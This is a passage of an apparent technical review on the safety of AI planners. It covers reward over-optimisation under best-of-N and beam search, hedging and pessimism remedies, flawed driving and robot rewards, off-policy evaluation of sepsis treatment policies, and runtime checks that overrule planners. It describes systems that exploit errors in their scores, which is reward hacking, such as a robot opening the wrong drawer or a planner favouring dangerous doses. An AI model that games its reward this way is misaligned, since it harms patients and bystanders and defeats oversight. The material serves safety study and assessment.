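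A related limit is easier to apply to hazards. If the original policy proposes a dangerous action with probability *q*, best-of-*N* selects one with probability at most *N* × *q*. For example, an insulin agent that makes 288 decisions a day and proposes a dangerous dose once in 10,000 samples would, without selection, give such a dose about once every 35 days. If it instead picked the highest-scoring of 100 samples for each decision, and dangerous doses scored highest, it would give one almost three times a day.

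The KL limit says nothing about whether the selected actions are better. Kwa and colleagues showed that with heavy-tailed errors, a policy can earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward with a divergence close to zero, and still be no more useful than the original. A guarantee about true value also needs a limit on the score's errors. Bakshi and Bose (2026), in *Goodhart in the Planner*, supply one: the true gain from picking the top candidate can fall short of the predicted gain by at most

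$$\sigma_e\sqrt{N-1}$$

where σ<sub>e</sub> is the standard deviation of the errors across the candidates. For 100 candidates, that is nearly 10 standard deviations. The shortfall in the table above was only 1.77, but a developer who knows nothing about the errors except their spread can't rule out the worst case.

### Overestimation in beam search

How much search a score can support depends on its quality. Dalal, Hallak and colleagues (2026), in *More Test-Time Compute Can Hurt*, assume that one candidate is right, all the others are wrong, and the score has normal errors with standard deviation σ. If the right candidate's true quality is higher by Δ, they predict that search helps up to about

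$$\hat{n} = 1 + \exp\left(\frac{\Delta^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

candidates. This is between 2 and 3 when Δ equals σ, about 8 when Δ is twice σ, and 91 when it is three times σ. Improving the score therefore extends the useful range of search very quickly.

The researchers tested two scores on 5,975 questions from ten subjects, including mathematics, medicine and logic. One was perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to the model that wrote it. The other came from a separate model trained to judge whether each reasoning step is correct. The search made no selection at width 1 and chose among 16 candidates at each step at width 4.

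| Language model | Perplexity, width 1 to 4 | Trained step checker, width 1 to 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.3% to 71.4% | 71.7% to 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.7% to 54.3% | 59.2% to 65.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 42.4% to 38.5% | 42.3% to 51.2% |

With the same models and search method, extra computation helped with only one of the two scores. The evidence that wider search made results worse is weaker, because the two declines are not much larger than their standard errors. The experiment also stopped at width 4, so it didn't show where the better score would fail.

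The logs showed near-ties between candidates' scores, a warning sign that can be detected without knowing the correct answers. In one subject, the top two candidates' perplexity scores differed by less than 0.1 in 44% of selections. On one biology question, the search dropped the right line of reasoning for a wrong one that scored 0.009 higher.

### Hedging

If the highest score is likely to contain a large error, a planner can rely on it less. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, call this hedging. One version works as follows:

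1. The developer collects a set of sample answers and obtains both the proxy score and the true reward for each.
2. An algorithm uses these to estimate how the true reward of the selected answer changes as selection becomes stricter. It chooses the strictness, λ, at which the true reward peaks.
3. In use, the system draws *N* candidates and picks one at random, with probabilities that favour high scores:

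$$\Pr(\text{pick } i) = \frac{e^{\lambda U_i}}{\sum_j e^{\lambda U_j}}$$

When λ = 0, the method is equally likely to pick any candidate. As λ grows, it approaches ordinary best-of-*N*. For two candidates that score 2 and 1, it picks the higher-scoring one 73% of the time when λ is 1 and 99% when λ is 5.

In a controlled test with 60,000 answers to one prompt, the researchers made the proxy wrong only in the top 5% of scores, where higher scores meant lower true reward. As the number of candidates grew, Best-of-*N* improved and then got worse. From about 50 candidates upwards, hedging achieved about 10% more true reward than Best-of-*N*. The researchers also trained small reward models on preference data in which a quarter of the labels were wrong. Over-optimisation appeared again in some runs, and a suitable λ avoided it. When a proxy disagreed with the true reward throughout, the best choice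 was λ = 0, which ignores the score. The "true" reward in this second test came from a larger learned model, so the result shows agreement with a better model, not with real outcomes.

The first step is the main difficulty. A developer can pay for expert ratings of chatbot answers, but the true reward of a drug dose is what happens to the patient. Hedging also gives up some benefit when the score is good, and it makes the agent's choice partly random, which a hospital may find hard to accept. The algorithm also assumes that the true reward has a single peak. The example with the 10-point fault breaks this assumption because the true value rises again once the planner has several faulty candidates to choose from.

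### Pessimism

A pessimistic planner lowers the score of any candidate that it has reason to distrust. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, base this distrust on how unfamiliar an answer is:

1. A language model writes typical answers to a set of training questions.
2. The reward model converts each answer into a list of internal numbers. A second, smaller network learns to predict those numbers.
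3. In use, the system measures the second network's prediction error on each candidate. The error is small for familiar kinds of answer and tends to be large for unusual ones.
4. The system subtracts a multiple of this error from the candidate's reward and picks the highest result.

The researchers generated up to 512 answers per question with Llama-3.2-3B, a small open model. They trained the second network only on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and also tested it on two harder sets. The table shows accuracy at the number of answers that gave the best result and at 512 answers.

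| Questions | Reward alone | Reward minus penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% to 71.5% | 82.6% to 81.1% | 81.3% to 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5% to 8.5% | 12.3% to 10.1% | 13.6% to 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3% to 1.7% | 18.5% to 11.0% | 22.9% to 22.1% |

The penalty prevented most of the loss on GSM8K. On the harder sets, the system did best when it chose the most familiar answer without using the reward model, so an evaluation should include that method as a baseline.

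Calculating the penalty takes about as much computation as calculating the reward, which matters when the agent has a deadline. The developer also has to choose the size of the penalty and the design of the second network. Larger networks that predicted the numbers more accurately gave worse results, because their predictions were also accurate for unusual answers. A familiar answer can still be unsafe, and a patient with a rare condition may need an unusual treatment, which this method would penalize.

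### Speed, comfort and clearance as rewards

Robot designers often write the reward by hand, combining terms for progress or speed, comfort (avoiding hard braking and sharp turns) and clearance from people and obstacles. Each term guards against a different kind of bad behaviour. *Zero-Human Demonstration End-to-end Autonomous Driving with Trajectory Scorer* (2025) reports that a driving system trained only on safety terms avoided collisions well but drove inefficiently. Adding a progress term raised its overall score to 82.4, and adding a comfort term raised it to 85.3. *CorrectionPlanner* (2026) also notes that a planner may avoid collisions by moving very slowly.

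When a score combines several terms, their weights determine which trade-offs the planner makes. *Driving is a Game* (2025) weights progress at 0.9, comfort at 0.15 and collisions at −1.5. A simpler planner that just added such terms, with progress scored from 0 to 1, would accept a collision risk of up to 60% to make full progress instead of none, because 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9. Changing the weights had only a minor effect on the published system's results, but an average over test drives can hide a bad trade-off that arises in only a few situations.

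*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) calculates reward by multiplying progress by factors for speed, time to collision, comfort and other aspects of driving. Most factors range from 0.1 to 1, so a move that makes full progress but leaves too little time to avoid a collision may keep only a tenth of its reward. Such choices deserve scrutiny even in well-known systems, since *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) applied eight simple checks to published driving rewards and found flaws in nearly all of them.

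A learned reward can have faults that can't be found by inspecting weights. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using a reward model that judged success from camera images. The robot's success rate rose by 10.2 percentage points, but the rate of failures in which it opened the wrong drawer rose by 10.9 points. On a real robot arm, training raised such failures from 8.3% to 24.2% of attempts. Training on the simulator's own record of success didn't have this effect.

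The reward model distinguished successes from failures well overall, because most failed attempts made little progress, but it could barely distinguish the right drawer from the wrong one. A developer who checked only the model's overall accuracy and the robot's success rate would have seen nothing wrong, yet in a hospital pharmacy the wrong drawer could hold the wrong drug. Luo and colleagues used the reward for training, but a planner that used it to choose between movements would be exposed to the same error at every decision.

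### When simulated robots search harder

Bakshi and Bose tested decision-time search directly. Their planner started from a policy that copied demonstrations, generated 256 variations of its next 20 steps, and blended them, weighting each according to a learned score. A gentle search weights all the variations almost equally, while a hard search gives nearly all the weight to those with the highest scores. The table shows the robot's average true reward and success rate on a drawer-opening task.

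| Score | Gentle search | Hard search |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from 500 computer-labelled comparisons | 707 (18 of 20) | 504 (11 of 20) |
| Learned from 300 human-labelled comparisons | 851 (20 of 20) | 216 (0 of 20) |
| True reward | – | 1,090 (10 of 10) |

Without any search, the original policy earned 898 and opened the drawer every time. Hard search did better than the original policy when it used the true reward, so the fault lay in the learned scores.

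Standard accuracy tests did not reveal the faults in the scores. The score learned from human labels agreed with 97% of the comparisons held back for testing, the highest of any score in the study, but it led to the worst behaviour. The score learned from computer labels agreed with 88%, but its correlation with the true reward was only 0.07 on the planner's own candidates. On a window-opening task, however, search improved the result with every set of labels.

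Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, measured safety as well as success. A simulator predicted the result of each candidate movement, and the software gave equal weight to a safety score and a task score. With accurate predictions, going from 1 to 75 candidates cut the share of runs with a safety violation from 10.3% to 4.5%. When the researchers added errors to the predictions, the share fell only to 9.1%.

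In one group of human-robot interaction tasks, increasing the search from 30 to 75 candidates reduced safe completion from 82% to 70% and raised violations from 10% to 18%. The researchers picked out this group after seeing the results, and each figure comes from only 50 runs, but a larger set of runs showed a similar fall in safe completion, from 77% to 64%.

Hedging helped a little, raising safe completion by about four points when the simulator was wrong about how strongly the arm would respond, and by about one point when it was wrong about where objects were. Khattar and colleagues also tried an automatic method for choosing the weights. For errors in object positions, the method set the weight on safety to zero.

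### Tests an assessor could demand

An assessor could ask for a plot of the true outcome against the compute budget. It should run from no search to beyond the largest budget the agent will use, so that any downturn is visible. The outcome has to be something the planner doesn't optimise, such as recorded contacts with people. The assessor also needs separate curves for different hazards and groups of tasks. In the study by Khattar and colleagues, safe completion across all tasks was higher with 75 candidates than with one, which hid the decline in the human-robot interaction group.

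The agent should also have a fixed maximum budget, set below any downturn in the plot. The software should limit the number of candidates as well as the time, because a faster chip would evaluate more candidates in the same time. A developer who wants to raise the candidate limit should have to repeat the tests.

The third test is to check the score on the candidates that the planner generates and selects, since its accuracy on average candidates is weak evidence of its accuracy on these. A developer can save these candidates, have independent experts or a more accurate simulator rank pairs of them, and measure how often the score gives the same ranking. Bakshi and Bose used 100 such pairs to decide how much their planner should search. The robot then opened the drawer in all 50 runs and kept 94% of the original policy's reward. For the score learned from human labels, the method correctly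 selected no search.

Those rankings came from the true reward, which a real developer wouldn't have. When the person who had labelled the training data ranked the pairs instead, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs, because the score and the ranking had the same mistakes. With a second person's rankings, it succeeded in all 10. Another option is to collect training labels on the planner's own attempts. Using half of the 500 labels this way raised the reward under hard search from 504 to 834.

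All three tests are harder to run in medicine. A robot can try the same drawer again with a different movement, but a patient receives only one of the treatments the planner compared, and hospital records don't show what the others would have done.

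## Judging treatment plans from hospital records

Developers can't try an untested sepsis treatment policy on patients, because a bad policy could kill someone. Developers usually start with hospital records, which show what doctors did and what happened next. Off-policy evaluation uses these records to estimate how a different policy would have performed.

### The AI Clinician

The best-known example is the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of intravenous fluid and vasopressors for sepsis patients in intensive care. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues presented it in 2018 in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They built it from 17,083 admissions in MIMIC-III, a public database from a Boston hospital, and tested it on 79,073 admissions elsewhere in the United States.

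The researchers divided each stay into four-hour steps. At each step, an algorithm used 48 variables, such as blood pressure and laboratory results, to assign the patient to one of 750 states. The policy then chose one of 25 actions, which combined five levels of fluid with five levels of vasopressor. The reward was +100 if the patient survived and −100 if the patient died, with no rewards at earlier steps. The researchers counted how often each action led from one state to another, and calculated the policy with the highest expected reward. The resulting policy, like ACAS X, is a table computed in advance.

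Komorowski and colleagues estimated the policy's value in the test hospitals at 84.5, compared with 56.9 for the doctors. Without discounting, that difference would mean about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Mortality was also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the doses the policy recommended. The researchers said the system still needed clinical trials.

### Weighting patients by agreement

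The estimate of 84.5 came from importance weighting. This method gives more weight to patients whose doctors acted as the new policy would have. The weight of patient *i* is

$$w_i = \prod_t \frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

where the top of the fraction is the probability that the new policy takes the recorded action *a<sub>t</sub>* in state *s<sub>t</sub>*, and the bottom is the probability that doctors take it. The policy's estimated value is the weighted average of the patients' rewards, Σ*w<sub>i</sub>R<sub>i</sub>* / Σ*w<sub>i</sub>*.

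Suppose the new policy always picks one action in each state, and doctors pick the same one half the time. Each agreement doubles a patient's weight, and a single disagreement reduces it to zero. About one patient in 1,024 would have treatment that matches the policy at all ten of ten decisions, so a test set of 3,855 patients would contain about four of them. The estimated mortality would be 25% if one of those four died and 50% if two did.

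The effective sample size shows how much information is left after weighting:

$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

With equal weights, the effective sample size is the number of patients. If 99 patients have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 100, it is 199² / 10,099, or about 3.9. The weighted average over those 100 patients is about as reliable as an ordinary average over four.

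The test set of 3,855 patients comes from *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), in which Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues trained their own sepsis policy on MIMIC-III. On average, only 25 of the patients had a weight above zero, so the effective sample size could not exceed 25. *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (2019), by the same group, puts the number at a few dozen. The number is higher than four partly because short stays are easier to match. The 25 patients had an average of 3.7 decisions each, compared with 13 for the whole group, so the estimate rests on little evidence about people who stay ill for longer. Even a policy that always took the doctors' most common action matched only 167 patients.

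The AI Clinician's developers reduced this problem by testing a policy that takes the recommended action 99% of the time and one of the other 24 actions otherwise, so every patient keeps some weight. But if doctors choose the recommended action and another action equally often, a patient who gets the recommended one still counts about 2,400 times as much as a patient who gets the other.

### Why withholding treatment looked good

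In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), Jeter, Josef and colleagues pointed out that in most of the 500 versions of the model built for the original paper, a policy of never giving fluids or vasopressors oddly scored higher than the doctors did.

Gottesman and colleagues found the same pattern in one of their own estimates and explained it. Only untreated patients match a no-treatment policy, and they were less ill to begin with. The weighting therefore compares healthier patients with everyone else.

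Jeter and colleagues argued that this also hides dangerous recommendations. If doctors treat a very ill patient who dies anyway, the death counts against the doctors. A policy that would have withheld treatment differs from what they did, so the death barely affects its score. The researchers rebuilt the system using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. For one patient, the rebuilt policy recommended no treatment during hours of dangerously low blood pressure. Their version used sicker patients and one-hour steps, so the original might have made different recommendations.

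*Trajectory Inspection* (Ji, Oberst and colleagues, 2020) stayed closer to the original by following its published code, and compared the recommendations with patients' notes. In one state, most measurements were normal and doctors typically gave 30 millilitres of fluid and no vasopressor. The policy recommended 848 millilitres and a vasopressor, which doctors had chosen in only 6 of 632 cases. One patient in this state was recovering well from heart surgery, and the extra fluid would probably have raised the risk of fluid in the lungs. The model also predicted that some patients would leave intensive care within four hours of receiving vasopressors, which is implausible because doctors first wean patients off these drugs.

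Lower mortality among patients who received the doses a policy recommends is also weak evidence that the policy is good. Gottesman and colleagues found this pattern for their own policy, but also for a policy of random treatment and a policy of no treatment. Sicker patients receive larger doses and die more often, so a policy that mostly recommends small doses will tend to match the treatment that survivors received.

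### Fitted Q-evaluation

Another method, fitted Q-evaluation, doesn't require a patient's whole treatment to match. It trains a model *Q(s,a)* to predict the total future reward if a patient in state *s* receives action *a* and the new policy makes every later decision:

1. The developer takes every recorded step: the state, the doctor's action, the immediate reward *r* and the next state *s′*.
2. For each step, the current model predicts the value of continuing from *s′* under the new policy π.
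3. The developer retrains the model so that its prediction for the recorded step comes closer to

$$r + \gamma\,Q(s',\pi(s'))$$

where γ is the discount factor.

4. After many repetitions, the average prediction for patients at the start of their stay is the policy's estimated value.

Suppose a doctor gives fluids and the patient's blood pressure recovers. If the model's estimate for the new state's value is 0.80 and the discount factor γ is 0.99, the target for that step is about 0.79. The step is useful even if the new policy would choose a different treatment from the doctor's at every other step.

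The method still needs predictions for the new policy's own actions. Where doctors rarely took those actions, the model has to extrapolate from other patients, and no one can use the records to check whether those predictions are right.

Both methods also assume that the state includes every confounder, meaning every factor that influences both the treatment and the outcome. If doctors treat patients who look grey and confused more aggressively, and the record doesn't mention those signs, the treatment will appear more harmful than it is. The resulting policy also depends on how researchers summarise the state. When Gottesman and colleagues sorted the same patients into 100 groups from different random starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the first one on only 26% of treatments.

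### The Korean stroke study

A recorded confounder can also mislead an evaluation. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026) studied 44,894 patients from a South Korean registry who had strokes caused by a blocked blood vessel. A learned policy chose among six treatments, mostly combinations of drugs that prevent clots and lower cholesterol. It chose once soon after the stroke and once at discharge. The reward depended mainly on disability three months later, on a scale from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (death).

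Each patient had only two treatment decisions, but some treatments were so rare that importance weighting left an effective sample size of 94, or 0.21% of the patients. Rhee therefore relied on fitted Q-evaluation. The table shows the policy's estimated gain over the doctors under different reward functions.

| Reward | Estimated gain | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability at three months | +0.0069 | +0.0001 to +0.0140 | 0.048 |
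| The same, with a penalty for early worsening | +0.0101 | +0.0058 to +0.0145 | 0.0002 |
| Disability at three months, baseline prognosis removed | +0.0033 | −0.0011 to +0.0077 | 0.132 |
| Disability and early worsening, baseline prognosis removed from both | +0.0025 | −0.0024 to +0.0075 | 0.291 |
| Disability at one year (35,744 patients) | +0.0133 | +0.0062 to +0.0205 | 0.001 |
| Disability at one year, baseline prognosis removed | −0.0004 | −0.0050 to +0.0040 | 0.843 |

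One point on the disability scale is worth 0.167, so a gain of +0.0101 is only about 6% of a point. The small *p*-value (0.0002) means that chance alone is unlikely to explain the gain, but the gain could still have a cause other than better treatment.

#### Removing baseline prognosis

To remove baseline prognosis, Rhee trained a separate model to predict each patient's disability from information other than treatment. Its predictions explained 70% of the variation in outcomes. The new reward was the difference between the actual and predicted result:

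$$r = -\frac{\text{actual disability} - \text{predicted disability}}{6}$$

Suppose one patient has a predicted disability score of 4 and ends up at 3, while another has a predicted score of 1 and ends up at 1. Based on disability alone, the first patient's reward is −0.50 and the second's is −0.17, so the second patient's treatment looks more successful. After the subtraction, the first patient's reward is +0.17 and the second's is 0, because only the first did better than expected.

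If the evaluation worked perfectly, subtracting the prediction would change the value of both policies by the same amount, because the prediction depends on the patient and not on the treatment. The smaller gain suggests that part of the original gain came from differences between patients rather than from the policy. But each reward also produced a somewhat different policy, which may explain some of the change.

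Most of the problem came from the three-month outcome. When Rhee removed prognosis from that outcome but kept the original penalty for early worsening, the estimate fell from +0.0101 to −0.0065.

#### Why the standard check missed it

Rhee also calculated an E-value, which measures how strongly an unrecorded factor would have to be linked to both treatment and outcome to explain a result away. The E-value for the gain of +0.0101 was 18.37. Taken at face value, this means only an implausibly strong hidden factor could account for the gain.

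However, the registry did record how severe each stroke was. Severity distorted the estimate through the reward, and an E-value doesn't test for that. The E-value also depended heavily on the standard error. It requires a ratio of risks, which Rhee had to derive from the gain divided by its standard error, so a tiny gain can have a large E-value if the estimate is precise enough. Two other ways of calculating the standard error gave E-values of 36 and 302.

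#### How far the result goes

Other analyses supported the same conclusion. A simpler method showed an apparent benefit from statins, but that benefit shrank by 75% once Rhee removed the effect of prognosis. None of the treatment comparisons showed a significant reduction in further strokes.

The study doesn't prove that the policy has no benefit. Rhee estimates that subtracting the prediction may remove up to 27% of a real effect, and the study could have missed gains smaller than about 0.006. Doctors at these specialist hospitals also follow guidelines closely, which leaves little room for improvement.

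### When doctors stop treatment

End-of-life care is another confounder. Lactate builds up in the blood when organs don't get enough oxygen, and sepsis guidelines recommend using it to guide treatment. But when a patient is dying, doctors may withdraw vasopressors and focus on comfort. If the records don't label this decision, they show very ill patients with high lactate receiving less treatment, and a model may learn to copy that.

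In *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management*, Ren and Liao (2026) compared two models trained on MIMIC-III. One learned to imitate doctors and received their earlier doses as input. The other did not receive those doses and also learned from outcomes. The imitation model matched the doctors' doses more closely and scored slightly higher on fitted Q-evaluation (65.3 vs. 63.4).

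The researchers then raised the lactate values in patients' records and left everything else unchanged. At moderate to high lactate levels, the imitation model reduced treatment by about 15%, while the other model increased it by about 10%. Ren and Liao attribute the reduction to end-of-life care, but without labels they can't confirm this. Raising lactate alone may also create combinations of measurements that real patients don't have. Still, the test is easy to run, and it revealed a worrying response that did not show up in the standard scores.

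Developers can try to exclude such patients. The AI Clinician's developers left out patients whose doctors had given them vasopressors and then stopped, and who died within 24 hours of the end of the data. A rule like this can miss patients who died later.

### Treatments that doctors rarely give

*Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) measured how much an evaluation can depend on guesses about rare treatments. It used ICU-Sepsis, a simulator built from MIMIC-III that has 713 patient states and 25 actions. Doctors had taken the action more than 20 times in only 2,238 of the 17,825 combinations of state and action, so the simulator's results for the other 87% are guesses.

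By default, ICU-Sepsis treats a rare action as if it had the average effect of the common actions in the same state. It can instead treat every rare action as fatal. The table gives the estimated share of patients who survive under each of these rules, and under a third in which every rare action saves the patient.

| Policy | Rare actions are fatal | Rare actions are average | Rare actions save the patient |
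|---|---|---|---|
| Random treatment | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |
| Doctors | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Best policy that uses only common actions | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |

Under the default rule, random treatment appears almost exactly as good as the doctors' treatment. The doctors' range is wide because nearly half of simulated patients receive at least one rare action.

Alif and colleagues suggest reporting the whole range for each policy. One policy is definitely better than another in the simulator only if its lowest value is above the other's highest. By this standard, even the best policy in the table doesn't beat the doctors, since its lowest value is 0.875 and their highest is 0.892. If rare actions are assumed to be no better than the average common one, the doctors' highest value is 0.782, and the policy does beat them. That assumption can be wrong, for instance if a treatment is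 rare because it is new.

Among comparisons where rare actions matter, this assumption raised the share that were certain from 6.6% to 46.3%. The researchers also tested the method on a simulator with known results. When the method had the exact probabilities for common actions, none of its 152,237 definite conclusions was wrong. When it had to estimate those probabilities from data, as it would with real records, about one in ten was wrong. The ranges don't account for confounding in the common actions.

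### R-LLMC

All of these problems bear on a recent system that uses a language model to plan sepsis treatment. Pei, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection*, call it R-LLMC. Every four hours it works as follows:

1. A language model trained to imitate doctors reads the patient's current measurements and assigns a probability to each of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor.
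2. The system draws eight candidates using these probabilities.
3. A critic, which is a separate model trained on survival, gives two estimates of each candidate's long-term value. The system sets aside candidates for which the two estimates differ too much, unless that would leave none.
4. It selects the remaining candidate with the highest value, using the lower of the two estimates.
5. Another language model writes a rationale for the selected action.

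The system writes the rationale after choosing a treatment, so a persuasive rationale can't influence the choice. The rationale also can't reveal why the system made that choice, because the model that writes it isn't given the critic's scores. A doctor should read it as a description of the patient's condition, not as evidence that the treatment is right.

The design makes one part of off-policy evaluation easier, because Pei and colleagues derived an exact formula for the probability of each action. Importance weighting requires these probabilities, and developers often can't calculate them for a planner that samples and searches. For example, if the language model gives the critic's top-ranked action a probability of 10%, the chance that at least one of eight draws includes it is 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. This chance depends on the number of draws, so the number of candidates is part of the policy.

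#### The estimated gain

The researchers estimated R-LLMC's value at 0.881 and the doctors' at 0.667 on 500 MIMIC-III patients held out of training. The gain was 0.214, with a 95% interval from 0.091 to 0.300. The reward was +1 for survival and −1 for death, discounted by a factor of 0.99 per step. The language model doesn't appear to be the source of the gain, since replacing it with a small numerical network gave an estimate of 0.880.

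The gain is suspiciously large. Of the 500 patients, 15.2% died. If all 500 had survived with the same lengths of stay, the average value would have been about 0.92, so a value of 0.881 would mean that only about 2% died. Pei and colleagues warn against reading their values as changes in mortality, but survival is the only outcome in the reward.

The same method also produced some impossible results. It estimated the value of random treatment at −1.498, although the lowest possible value is −1. A version of R-LLMC that ignored disagreement between the critic's estimates was estimated at 1.022, above the highest possible value of 1.

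#### How many patients support it

The effective sample size for R-LLMC was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient carried two-thirds of the total weight. Small differences between a policy and what doctors do multiply over many decisions, so the effective sample size can be this low even when the two are similar. Even a network trained only to imitate doctors had an effective sample size of 2.5.

Pei and colleagues used a doubly robust estimate, which starts with fitted Q-evaluation and uses the weighted records to correct its errors. Fitted Q-evaluation alone gives a gain of 0.118, so nearly half of the estimated gain of 0.214 comes from the corrections. By the end of the patients' stays, those corrections depend on the equivalent of about two patients. They also capped 47% of the probability ratios used in the weights, but removing the cap barely changed the result.

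Given how many patients died, the doctors' true value was roughly 0.64, but fitted Q-evaluation put it at 0.567. This error of about 0.07 is large relative to the gain of 0.118, though some of it may cancel out when the two policies are compared. The published intervals don't help much in judging the gain because they leave out the uncertainty from training the models.

#### Confounding and rare treatments

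It isn't clear whether R-LLMC shares the stroke study's fault. Its reward is survival, not adjusted for how ill each patient was at the start. But the evaluation accounts for 20 variables, including lactate and an organ failure score, which may capture most of the differences in severity. Repeating the evaluation with each patient's predicted survival subtracted from the reward would show whether the gain remains.

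End-of-life care could also have affected the language model, which learned from doctors' decisions in the same database. In the first three decisions of each stay, R-LLMC was more likely to start vasopressors when lactate was high, which is reassuring. But doctors are more likely to withdraw treatment later in a stay, so a test like Ren and Liao's should also cover later decisions.

R-LLMC stays closer to the records because it chooses among candidate actions that resemble doctors' choices. When the critic could choose among all 25 actions, the researchers had to cap 92% of the ratios. But an action can be common overall and still rare for a particular kind of patient. A range like the one Alif and colleagues propose would show how much of the gain depends on such cases.

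#### A second hospital

Pei and colleagues also evaluated R-LLMC on 571 patients at a hospital in Beijing, where 34% of patients died. They kept the original language model, trained a new critic on local records and considered only vasopressor doses. They blended each policy with the doctors' usual behaviour to prevent a few patients from dominating the result.

The estimated gain was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the data are consistent with no benefit. Blending makes any real gain smaller, which may explain part of the drop. It also makes policies harder to tell apart. Random treatment, blended in the same way, scored the same as the doctors' treatment.

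### What records can establish

Records can be enough to reject a policy. Even without knowing a policy's exact value, doctors can see that it leaves dangerously low blood pressure untreated or orders a large volume of fluid for someone who is recovering well. A developer can also drop a policy if its apparent benefit disappears once the reward accounts for how ill patients were.

Justifying a trial requires stronger evidence than R-LLMC has. The effective sample size should be large enough to include patients with long stays as well as short ones. The gain should remain after the developer removes the effect of baseline prognosis, and it shouldn't depend on optimistic guesses about rare treatments. Doctors should have reviewed the cases where the policy differs most from their own practice. A policy that makes small changes to current care is more likely to meet these standards, and Gottesman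 and colleagues consider records better suited to refining existing treatments than to discovering new ones.

Records can occasionally support a claim of benefit without a new trial. They do this best when an earlier trial assigned the relevant treatments at random, because the probabilities are then known and the patient's condition didn't influence the choice. Suppose a trial randomly gave 1,000 patients one of two starting doses, and a new policy picks between the same doses according to blood pressure. About 500 patients would have received the dose the policy would pick, all with equal weight, so the effective sample size is about 500. This works for one decision or a few, but if the trial had randomised ten such decisions in a row, only about one of the 1,000 patients would match the policy throughout.

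## Independent checks that can overrule the planner

A planner that performs well on average in records and trials may still choose a dangerous action in a particular case. A runtime check, which is a simple, separately tested component, can limit the harm by blocking or replacing the planner's action during use.

Independent checks already save lives. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in an F-16 fighter, which dived from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes how an automatic system called Auto GCAS predicted a collision with the ground, rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive. Because the system acts on the aircraft's predicted path, whatever the reason for the dive, the same design can guard against an AI planner's mistakes.

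### The Simplex pattern

Engineers call the usual design the Simplex architecture, which *GURU* (2026), a paper on automating engineering work, credits to Sha (2001). It combines a complex planner, a simple backup controller and a switch that decides which of them controls the machine:

1. The planner proposes an action.
2. The switch predicts the state that the action would lead to.
3. It then predicts what would happen if the backup took over from that state.
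4. If the backup could still keep the system safe, the switch accepts the action. Otherwise the backup takes over now.

Step 3 is necessary because failure can become unavoidable before it happens. A car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. If the system starts in a state that the backup can handle, every accepted action leads to another such state, so the backup can still take over when the switch rejects an action. This argument holds however the planner chooses its actions.

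For a robot that approaches a wall, the backup is to brake. The stopping distance is

$$d = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the delay before the brakes act and *a* is the deceleration. At 1 m/s, with a delay of 0.3 seconds and a deceleration of 1 m/s², the robot needs 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 metres. At 2 m/s it needs 2.6 metres.

Suppose the switch runs every 0.1 seconds and the robot is 0.95 metres from the wall. If the planner proposes to continue at 1 m/s, the robot will be 0.85 metres away at the next check, so the switch accepts the proposal. At that check, continuing again would leave only 0.75 metres, so the switch rejects the proposal and brakes. The robot stops 5 centimetres from the wall.

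The result depends on an accurate model of the backup. On a slippery floor that halves the deceleration, the robot would need 1.3 metres to stop. A switch still set for 0.8 metres would activate the backup too late, and the robot would hit the wall. Real designs therefore include a margin.

Engineers can calculate the safe states in advance, or have the switch simulate the backup during use, as Iqbal's robot does to find its latest braking time. Calculating in advance reduces the computation needed during use but becomes very difficult with many variables. Simulation works better in changing surroundings, but its predictions get less accurate further ahead.

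The switch and the backup also need assurance, but they are small enough for engineers to test thoroughly or prove correct. Developers can then change the planner without repeating that work. Hobbs and colleagues still expect developers to have some confidence in the planner.

A check that intervenes too often also causes problems. One pilot told researchers that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn Auto GCAS off. Its designers ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above preventing collisions, and aimed for it to act only when less than 1.5 seconds remained, by which time an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

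### Shields and barrier functions

A shield applies the same idea to rules about sequences of actions. It overrides an action only if the action would certainly lead to a violation, according to *Follow the STARs* (2025). For example, the simulated delivery vehicle described earlier is allowed only about 20 time steps in unsafe zones. A shield could count the steps already spent there and block a turn into an unsafe zone if even the quickest way out would exceed the limit. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) explains that a shield needs at least an approximate model of which actions are unsafe in each situation.

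A control barrier function adjusts the planner's action instead of replacing it. Engineers define a function *h* that is positive inside the safe region and zero at its edge. A filter then picks the action *u* closest to the planner's choice that satisfies

$$\dot{h}(x,u) \ge -\alpha\,h(x)$$

where *x* is the state, ḣ is the rate at which *h* changes and α is a positive constant. The system can approach the edge, but only more and more slowly.

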